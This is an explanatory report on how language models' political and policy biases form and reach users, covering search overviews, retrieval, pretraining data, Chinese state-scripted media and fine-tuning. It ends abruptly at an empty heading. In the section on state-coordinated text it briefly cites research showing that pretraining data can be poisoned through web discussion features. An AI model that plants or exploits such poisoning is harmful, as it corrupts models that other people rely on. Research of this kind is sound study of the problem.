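# How language models' opinion biases reach users through synthesised answers

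## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results. Both reply with a synthesised answer, a single continuous text that the model writes from several sources, from its training, or from both. On contested matters, this answer can favour one side. The bias may come from the training text, later adjustments to the model, the wording of the question or the choice of sources. Readers may or may not adopt it.

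Many people already read these answers without seeking them out. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults and found that 58% ran at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues submitted 5,000 representative real-user queries to Google in December 2025 and received an AI overview for 51.5% of them.

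### One question, two kinds of answer

Suppose someone wants to know whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. A conventional results page offers about ten links, each showing a title and an outlet's name. One link might lead to *Myth or Measurement* (2021), by the economists Neumark and Shirley, which found that 79.2% of the estimates in the American research pointed to lower employment. Another might lead to the Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*. The reader can see that the two conflict and that one comes from a think tank, and can open either.

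A synthesised answer to the same question might be: "Most studies find small effects, although some find losses among teenagers." Both halves are defensible, but the reader cannot tell whether the system read both reviews or only one, or why it put the finding about teenagers in the subordinate clause.

Scrolling down to the ordinary results recovers little of this. Grossman and colleagues found that, for debate questions, only 24% of the pages returned by either the overview or the first page of search results appeared in both. The overviews drew on an average of about nine sources and displayed three until the user clicked for more. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of the domains AI Overviews drew on were missing from the top ten ordinary results.

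Some of the pages a model visits don't appear in its answer at all. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited roughly ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four, while Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figures are better evidence of how much citation practice can vary than of what current products do.

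In the Pew Research Center data, users clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of summaries cited at least three sources. The typical summary was 67 words long, which leaves little room for a dissenting study.

Ordinary search is not a neutral baseline either. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) studied political searches on Twitter. They separated the bias in the available posts from the bias that the ranking added, and found that both contributed to the bias in the results. But a ranked list keeps its items separate and shows the source of each, so a reader who distrusts the order can still compare them.

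### The route from training text to reader

An opinion about the minimum wage could enter at several points. The earliest is pretraining, the largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. If far more articles in that collection warn of job losses than dismiss that risk, the model may learn that a passage on the subject is more likely to continue with a warning.

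Post-training is all the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. In preference optimisation, they make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, often using a reward model, a second model trained to score responses as human raters would. Raters who reward answers that present both sides, or who share a political outlook, can influence what the model says about wages through preference optimisation, even if no one wrote a rule on the subject.

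The prompt comes next and contains the user's question, usually along with instructions from the company running the service that the user does not see. The same person could ask "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" or "Does raising the minimum wage help workers?", but the two questions tend to produce answers with different material.

Many systems then use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they answer from documents fetched for the question as well as from what the model learned in training. The retriever is the component that picks the documents. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a corpus of documents, an embedder and the language model itself. The embedder converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Source selection bias,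 a skew in which documents or viewpoints are available or chosen, can therefore arise because the corpus holds little from one side or because the embedder matches one side's vocabulary more readily.

Some answers are written without retrieval. Kirsten and colleagues found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o could choose whether to search, it gave a median of zero links per question, compared with nine for AI Overviews. Any view expressed in an answer without retrieval has to come from the training or the prompt.

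In the last step, summarising, the model compresses its material into a few sentences. Its choice of which facts to include, omit or stress can skew the answer even if every fact is true. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies this skew, which it calls informational bias. For example, an answer that reports only the 79.2% figure reads as a warning, while one that reports only the small size of the typical effect reads as reassurance, though both could pass a fact-check.

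### Having a slant, conveying it, changing a mind

A slant is a consistent lean towards one side, shown in stance, wording or choice of facts and measured against a stated baseline. Stance is a narrower term for the support, opposition or neutrality that a text expresses on a stated issue. Evidence that a model has a slant does not show that its answers convey it, and evidence that its answers convey it does not show that readers adopt it.

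Researchers can show that a model has a slant by questioning it repeatedly without giving it any documents, but what it writes in a working system may differ. Kim and colleagues gave models 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative statement to choose between, and scored the choices from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85 alone and −0.50 when it also received a retrieved document. Google's Gemma 2 9B became more liberal with a document, going from −0.14 to −0.25. Testing the models alone would therefore have overstated the first system's liberal slant and understated the second's. Even the scores with a document come from a forced choice between two statements, not from the kind of paragraph a user would read.

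Claims about synthesised answers need evidence from many actual answers. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An opening "yes" is a stance, even if the text below it presents the other side. A set of answers has a slant only if their stances consistently lean one way. A single screenshot is weak evidence because responses can change. When Kirsten and colleagues waited five minutes and repeated questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", the response changed in up to 27% of cases.

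Attitude shift measures whether readers adopt a slant. It is the change in a reader's stated opinion caused by an answer, measured against a comparison group or an earlier survey. Click counts do not measure belief. Agreement between readers and the answers they receive is weak evidence of a shift, because someone who already believes that minimum wages destroy jobs may phrase the question in a way that elicits that answer.

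The origin of the slant also limits what an experiment can establish. A default slant is the slant a model's answers have when nobody has asked for one. An induced slant is one that somebody has deliberately added by prompt, fine-tuning or editing. A study in which an induced slant shifts readers' opinions shows that this can happen, but it does not show whether the weaker and less uniform default slant of everyday answers has the same effect.

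### Slanted compared with what

Measuring slant in an answer requires a baseline. This can be the source documents, all published text on the subject, public opinion, expert judgement, or equal treatment of two sides. The minimum wage is an example of how far these baselines can differ.

Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026) reports public opinion from a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered US voters. Forty-two percent said that raising the minimum wage reduces the number of jobs, 34% said it does not and 25% were unsure. The Kent Clark Center sought expert judgement by asking a panel of academic economists whether a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. Harsanyi's opinion column *Biden and Krugman Are Misleading the Public about Minimum Wage* (2021) reports that 45% agreed, 14%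 disagreed and 33% were unsure.

Now take an answer that gives half its space to evidence of job losses and half to evidence against them.

| Baseline | Evidence on the minimum wage | Verdict on the half-and-half answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Suppose seven of ten retrieved documents report job losses | Leans towards "no job losses" |
| All published text | 79.2% of US estimates are negative (Neumark and Shirley), a partial stand-in | Leans towards "no job losses" |
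| Public opinion | 42% to 34% (Napolitan News Service) | Close to neutral |
| Expert judgement | 45% to 14% on a $15 minimum (Harsanyi) | Leans towards "no job losses" |
| Equal treatment | Half for each side, by definition | Neutral |

Neumark and Shirley make the same complaint about human authors. They found that economists' brief literature reviews commonly give the impression that the evidence is "roughly 50-50", but the count of estimates does not support this.

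Their opponents measure how large the job losses are relative to the pay rise that workers received. In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) report a median of −0.13 across 72 published studies, so a 10% rise in the affected workers' average wage goes with a fall of about 1.3% in their employment. A tally of signs would count such a result as a job loss because it is negative. Yet the Economic Policy Institute, in an article by one of the two economists, classes anything between −0.4 and zero as "small" and concludes that 90% of 21 studies covering broad groups of workers found small losses or none. Judged against that reading of the research, the half-and-half answer may overstate the case for job losses. The direction of its slant therefore depends on which reading it is compared with. Economists had not settled the matter by June 2026, when Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026)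 were still contesting the low estimates in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*.

The expert baseline is just as sensitive to wording. In 2015 the economists' panel considered whether a $15 minimum wage would leave low-wage employment "substantially lower", and the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* reported a near tie, 26% to 24%. The later statement dropped "substantially". Labels for sources need similar care. Lai and colleagues point out that "center" describes an outlet's position relative to others and does not mean the outlet is neutral. Developers and governments disagree about which baseline a deployed system should meet, but researchers measuring bias need only state which one they use.

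### A worked example

For example, a collection might hold 100 documents on the minimum wage, 50 reporting job losses and 50 reporting none. The retriever picks ten, of which seven report losses and three report none. The lean is the share reporting losses minus the share reporting none, so the full collection scores 0 and the retrieved set scores +0.4. The model then writes its answer, with one of four results.

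| Result | Split in the answer (losses to no losses) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 50 to 50 | 0 |
| Preservation | 70 to 30 | +0.4 |
| Amplification | 85 to 15 | +0.7 |
| Replacement by the model's own slant | 30 to 70 | −0.4 |

These labels describe outcomes, and the same outcome can have different causes. Kim and colleagues model the slant of a RAG system's output as R = s × E + L + ε. Here E is the slant of the retrieved documents, L is the model's slant without documents, s is how much a change in the documents' slant changes the output's slant, and ε is everything else, such as the effect of poor document quality. If E is +0.4 (a 70–30 split) and ε is zero, an even answer can come from a model that is unaffected by the documents and has no slant of its own (s = 0, L = 0), or from one that fully reflects the documents' slant but has an opposite slant that cancels it (s = 1, L =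 −0.4). If the documents are then reversed to 30–70, the first model's answer stays at 50–50, while the second's moves to −0.8, a 10–90 split.

Summarisation research defines fairness in several ways, which lead to different judgements of this example. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) distinguishes ratio fairness, where a summary matches the proportions of its sources, from equal fairness, where each side gets the same share regardless of those proportions. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) adopts the proportional standard, under which the 50–50 answer is unfair because the input is split 70–30. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) sets out both standards without favouring either.

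*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) instead measures what fraction of each side's distinct points the summary keeps. If the ten documents contain seven distinct arguments that jobs will be lost and three that they won't, an answer with three from each side looks balanced. But it keeps 43% of the job-loss arguments and all of the opposing ones, so it leans towards "no losses".

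These definitions cover only the documents that the summariser received. A 70–30 answer is faithful to its ten sources, so it passes on the retriever's selection bias in full, and a reader who checked every citation would find nothing wrong. The 50–50 answer departs from its sources and happens to match the full collection, but a model that always gives both sides equal weight would write the same thing if the collection were split 90–10. Detecting the selection bias requires a record of what the retriever left out, which outsiders seldom have. The logs that Strauss and colleagues examined generally listed only pages already filtered for relevance, and those for GPT-4o appeared to omit even relevant pages that the answer did not cite.

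## How opinions in pretraining text become a model's opinions

A language model already has tendencies before a user asks a question and a retriever can skew the answer. Most of the text behind those tendencies comes from pretraining. During pretraining, the model works through passages one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token the author wrote, then adjusts the model to make that token more probable in similar passages, without checking whether the author was right or fair.

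### Why frequent stances come back out

Suppose 100 otherwise similar passages contain the words "raising the minimum wage". In 70 of them the next words are "costs jobs", and in 30 they are "helps workers". Say the model gives probability q to "costs jobs" and 1 − q to "helps workers". The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the words that come next, so the average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). It is lowest, at 0.611, when q = 0.7, while an even-handed q = 0.5 gives 0.693. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text.

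The way a system chooses words from their probabilities can widen the split. A system that draws words in proportion to their probability will write "costs jobs" 70% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely continuation will write it every time, so a 70–30 split in the text becomes 100–0 in the answers.

Real passages are never this similar, and the model uses all the text before a word to predict it. After two paragraphs in the style of a union newsletter, "helps workers" may well be the more likely ending. A model's opinion on the minimum wage is therefore a set of tendencies that depend on the topic, style and language of the preceding text.

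Opinions also appear in the text in different proportions from those among people. One article copied to a thousand websites can supply a thousand training passages, unless the developer removes the copies. Slogans add to this distortion because every use pushes the model towards the same sequence of tokens, whereas people who defend a policy in their own words push it towards different sequences.

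The language of a prompt matters because Chinese and English text share few tokens, so a model answering a Chinese prompt draws mainly on patterns from Chinese text. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of this. They expect an institution to influence a model most when the institution publishes a lot, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country.

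### Training models further on partisan text

In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news outlets or Reddit. They then scored the models with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

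The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Adding more partisan text and repeating it more often did not drive the scores to the extremes.

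The comparison held the starting model fixed, so it is good evidence that training text can shift a model's opinions. But both models predate modern chatbots, and the scores come from a questionnaire, not from ordinary answers. The experiment also used text collections that the researchers had sorted by party, whereas ordinary training data is unsorted and its overall lean has to be measured.

### What open training collections contain

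Most companies keep their training data private. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, therefore studied three families of models whose developers publish theirs. They chose families whose pretraining collections do not overlap, drew random samples of documents, and excluded code, mathematics and non-English text.

| Pretraining collection | Model | Documents analysed | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
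|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 7B | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 7B, later phase | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 11B | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The ratio reached about 6.3 in OLMo's fine-tuning data. In the pretraining collections, about 94% to 95% of documents counted as neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics.

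Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, sorted the documents by political leaning. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary, political positions and what a document emphasised or omitted. The instructions used American definitions, with the left as Democratic or progressive and the right as Republican or conservative. Ceron and colleagues tested the pair on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. The pair identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its "left" labels were correct 83% of the time and its "right" labels 80%. On documents from the Dolma collection, it identified 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

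The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher than the table shows. Neutral documents mislabelled as left or right are another source of error. Neutral articles made up about 39% of the news test, but a far larger share of the training collections. When nearly all documents are neutral, mislabelling even a small percentage of them can produce a substantial share of the documents labelled left or right, and the news test cannot be used to estimate that share.

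As a cross-check, the researchers counted documents by the outlet that published them. In the three collections that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets with a known lean came from left-leaning ones. This supports the finding that the collections skew left, but it is weaker evidence of how far they skew, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were classed as left-leaning.

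The baseline for these ratios is an equal number of documents on each side. Ceron and colleagues want the composition of training data documented so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour back to it, but they do not argue that developers should balance the two sides.

### From documents to stances

Left-leaning documents in these collections often discuss minority rights or renewable energy, while right-leaning ones more often discuss gun laws, taxation or Christianity. Counting the documents on each side therefore does not show what the text says about any particular policy. To measure this, Ceron and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. The score for each policy excludes neutral documents and is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. It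 ranges from −1, if all the counted documents oppose the policy, to +1, if they all support it.

Four of the eight policies in RefinedWeb illustrate the calculation.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

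These labels contain errors too. GPT-5.4 mini had an average precision of 78% and an average recall of 84% across the eight policies, on a test set of 200 documents. It was least precise on law and order, at 69%. The two people who labelled the test set agreed well on environmental protection but only moderately on restrictive financial policy, so some of the apparent error reflects ambiguity in the documents.

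The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. The researchers rewrote each statement in several ways, including a negated version, and combined each version with 12 instructions. Each model answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A score near +1 or −1 means the model took the same side almost every time.

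Every collection of training documents leaned in favour of welfare, environmental protection, open foreign policy and a liberal society, and against the other four policies. The models mostly leaned the same way, except that Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration although its training documents leaned slightly against restricting it. The correlation between the stances of documents and models averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

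### What a correlation over eight issues cannot show

Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight points, one for each policy, so the uncertainty is large. Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be zero. Many of Pythia's answers were also invalid. The average correlation of 0.88 includes three pairs of fine-tuned models and fine-tuning data. The four pairs that involve only pretraining average 0.84.

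A correlation also cannot show whether training preserved, weakened or amplified the lean of the documents. It would be the same if every stance in the model were half as strong as in its training text, or twice as strong.

The choice of policies makes a high correlation easier to reach. Supporting four of the eight policies is left-leaning and supporting the other four is right-leaning, so any left-leaning document collection or model will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. A hypothetical model could side with the left on all eight policies every time, whatever the documents say about each. Its correlation, calculated from the counts that Ceron and colleagues published for RefinedWeb, would be 0.91, slightly above Falcon2's. Most of the observed agreement could therefore come from a shared general lean. There is some evidence of a more specific match on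 law and order, where both the documents and most of the models had weak stances.

The correlation also does not link a model's opinions to its own training data specifically. The pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon2 would probably match Dolma 3 about as well as it matches RefinedWeb. The result is consistent with models absorbing either the general lean of English-language writing online or the particular contents of one collection.

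Ceron and colleagues state that they have not shown causation. Showing that pretraining text causes a stance would require changing that text. Their strongest evidence on timing is that OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before any fine-tuning, which makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone created the lean.

### State-scripted text in Chinese training data

This is possible in China because some news articles there have an identifiable political origin. Central authorities, chiefly the Communist Party's Publicity Department, send newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They called the combined set "state-coordinated media".

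In their first study, they looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training collection that draws on a large archive of web pages. They compared sequences of five words and counted a match when the overlap passed a set threshold. Among pairs just above that threshold, one research assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and a second judged that 95% did. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24.0% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

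The matched documents outnumber those that overlap with Wikipedia articles by 12 to 1, when CulturaX is searched for both in the same way. This is a fairer comparison than the researchers' ratio of 41 to 1 against pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which compares copied passages with whole pages on one website.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded those sites would leave most of the material in place. Removing duplicates would not solve the problem either, because CulturaX had already been deduplicated and most matches share passages with a scripted article without reprinting it in full. People could also plant text deliberately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that text posted through public discussion features on web pages could enter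 pretraining data.

The makers of commercial models do not disclose their training data, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 20-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

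Repetition in the training data is a likelier explanation for the completions of state-coordinated phrases than formulaic phrases being easy to guess. The openings of these phrases had more possible endings in ordinary Chinese text than those of the comparison phrases, which should have made them harder to complete. But a model can memorise a slogan from a critical article that quotes it, so memorisation is evidence of exposure and does not by itself show an effect on the model's stance.

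### What scripting adds

In the third study, Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media, or ordinary web text from CulturaX with the state-coordinated matches removed. They then gave every version the same training in following instructions, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics.

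GPT-4o compared each of the retrained model's answers with the original model's, which had received the instruction training but no extra Chinese text. The win rate is the share of questions on which the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government, so 50% means no difference. After only 6,400 scripted documents, the win rate was almost 80%. It doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became.

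All three sets of documents raised the win rate, and scripted news raised it most. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web text both answered "yes" when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country". The version trained on other state-controlled news answered that China was not autocratic but described its system as a hybrid.

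The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most informative part of the design because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool of official and commercial newspapers and matched the articles by topic, year and length. Differences in language, period or general subject can therefore explain little of the gap, which leaves the script as the main explanation. Scripted articles had both a more favourable message and more uniform wording, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

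The match was imperfect because the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so a scripted article about a party congress might have been paired with one about a city council. Since the state controls the outlets in both sets, the gap measures only the effect of scripting on top of ordinary state control. Measuring the effect of state control as a whole would require a comparison with an independent Chinese-language press.

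The size of the effect probably does not carry over to commercial models. Llama was trained on the scripted articles near the end, and later training examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. In an ordinary training run, the articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. But the effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese, which suggests that later training can partly offset the influence of pretraining text.

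### The same question in two languages

Training on scripted news changed answers most when the questions were in Chinese. The effect was smaller in English but relatively large in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. If commercial models have been trained on similar material, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The fourth study by Waight and colleagues tested this prediction. They put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that raters saw each pair in one language and could not tell which answer came from the Chinese prompt. Nine research assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

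With a language model as the judge, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. It was 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The more capable model in each pair showed the wider gap. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese.

Researchers' questions may differ from what people actually ask, so the fifth study used real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from logs of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the logs opened with Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of those conversations, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay, and only 29 were looking for an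 answer.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media are likely to supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, then compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. The answers differed little, or were more critical in the national language, where the press was freest.

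The researchers name two main limitations. Their measure of state-coordinated media captures only some of the government's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects, such as what journalists decide not to write. Also, nobody can observe how the commercial models would have turned out without this text. The Llama experiment substitutes for that comparison, but its training differs from commercial training in ways that outsiders cannot fully know.

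### Whether newer models show the same pattern

Companies had retired most of the models in these studies by the time the results appeared. Waight and colleagues therefore built a companion website where they use newer models to repeat the memorisation test, the comparison between Chinese and English, and the comparison between countries. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the findings hold. Across 38 countries, the answers that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, gave in national languages still favoured those in power more where the media were less open.

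The pattern persisted after developers changed both their data and their fine-tuning, which makes its persistence useful evidence. However, the repeated studies do not provide a new test of the cause, because they compare finished models without changing their training data.

A favourable tone towards a government is also different from repeating its claims. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies had suggested. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to studies that asked a few models a small number of questions. Both sets of findings can be true, because a chatbot could reject a false story about Ukraine and still describe a government more warmly when answering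 in that government's own language.

### Whether the text simply reflects its speakers' views

A more ordinary explanation is that Chinese speakers think better of their government than English speakers do, and Chinese-language text reflects this. If so, a model that answers more favourably in Chinese reproduces a real difference in opinion, and state media have little effect on its answers. Those answers might not be slanted at all relative to the views of Chinese speakers.

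This is probably partly right. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web text made answers somewhat more favourable to the government, even after the researchers removed documents that matched state-coordinated media. But all three sets of documents were in Chinese, and scripted news had the largest effect, so language alone cannot account for the difference.

The differences between countries are also hard to explain by people writing warmly about their own country, since answers in Swedish or Danish generally did not favour Sweden or Denmark. When Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in each of the national languages, the link with press freedom largely disappeared, so the languages of less free countries do not make a model more positive about governments in general. But answers in those languages somewhat favoured China.

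This evidence does not rule out that people in less free countries sincerely support their governments more. Press freedom correlates with many other national characteristics, and 37 countries are too few to separate all their effects. Fine-tuning could also contribute if developers train their models less thoroughly in some languages than in others. This is a reasonable suspicion because the effect shrank after instruction training in Chinese.

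Public text is a poor record of private opinion where criticism is risky. Censors remove some criticism and writers hold back more, so its absence from a training collection can reflect either sincere support or enforced silence. A model trained to predict that text cannot distinguish the two. Separating them would require writing in the same language by people beyond the censors' reach, matched to domestic writing by topic and date, as Waight and colleagues matched their two sets of news.

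## How fine-tuning changes the opinions a model expresses

A pretrained model continues text. Given the question "Should the minimum wage go up?", it may answer, add more survey questions or continue the text as a newspaper column. Post-training teaches it to answer as an assistant would. On contested subjects, this includes learning whether to take a side, which side to take and how often to do so.

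### Who supplies the examples and the judgements

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample responses using the same penalty as pretraining, which makes each word of those responses more probable given the prompt. If most of the sample responses about the minimum wage decline to take a side, the model learns to decline.

Other language models often write the responses used for fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used two popular public datasets of this kind. In WildChat, real users wrote the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. In Alpaca, people wrote 175 sample tasks, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated tens of thousands more, along with the answers. One company's assistant can therefore pass its habits on to another developer's model without anyone choosing those habits.

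Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. For UltraFeedback, a language model rated responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Neither the people nor the model had to judge which opinion was better, but either may rate a response as more helpful because it expresses an opinion they favour.

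A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. In the usual method, the predicted chance that a judge picks response A over response B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, it is about 62%.

### How a reward changes an existing lean

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the solution to this problem:

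new probability of a response = (base probability × exp(β × reward)) / Z

β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses, A and B. The new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by exp(β × (A's reward − B's reward)).

Suppose a base model generates view A, that raising the minimum wage reduces employment, in 60% of its answers and view B, that it does not, in 40%. The odds of A over B are 1.5 to 1. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.5 and β is 1, the odds become 1.5 × 1.65, or about 2.47 to 1, a split of 71 to 29. If β were 2, the split would be 80 to 20.

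The reward would have to favour B by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5, to bring the model to an even split. Under the reward model's formula, judges would have to choose B in 60% of comparisons to produce that reward difference. Judges who were indifferent between the two views would leave the model at 60 to 40, because the reward multiplies the model's existing lean.

The formula gives the result of training all the way to the optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. Notation also varies. When Bhatia and colleagues describe training against a separate reward model, β is the weight on the penalty, so a larger β there means a smaller change.

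### Whose opinions the early assistants matched

The first large comparison of models before and after this kind of training is now mainly of historical interest. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score measures how far one set of answers would have to shift along the answer scale to match the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

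The base models expressed opinions closest to those of people with moderate views and low incomes, whereas OpenAI's tuned models expressed opinions closest to those of people who were liberal, well-off, well-educated and not religious.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
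| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched all of these groups, including liberals, less well than the base model did. It ended up closest to liberals because its match with them fell least. The match fell across all groups because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups disagree among themselves. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. A strong reward could produce this effect, since repeatedly multiplying the odds of a majority view leaves almost no probability for any other view.

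The tuned models' opinions best matched those of groups resembling the workers OpenAI had hired to judge responses. Many of these workers were young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The workers' opinions may have passed into the models, but Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that they did, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so tuning does not always shift a model's opinions toward these groups.

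Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted the scores from seven open reward models into answers to the same kind of survey question. The best matches, which were fairly consistent across the models, were people from the American South and people with less formal education. The result should have been different if reward models had simply absorbed the outlook of college-educated liberal judges. One possible explanation, which Elle did not test, is that a reward model with no strong preference on a survey question spreads its scores evenly across the answers, which would resemble the responses of whichever groups are most divided.

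### Following stances through training

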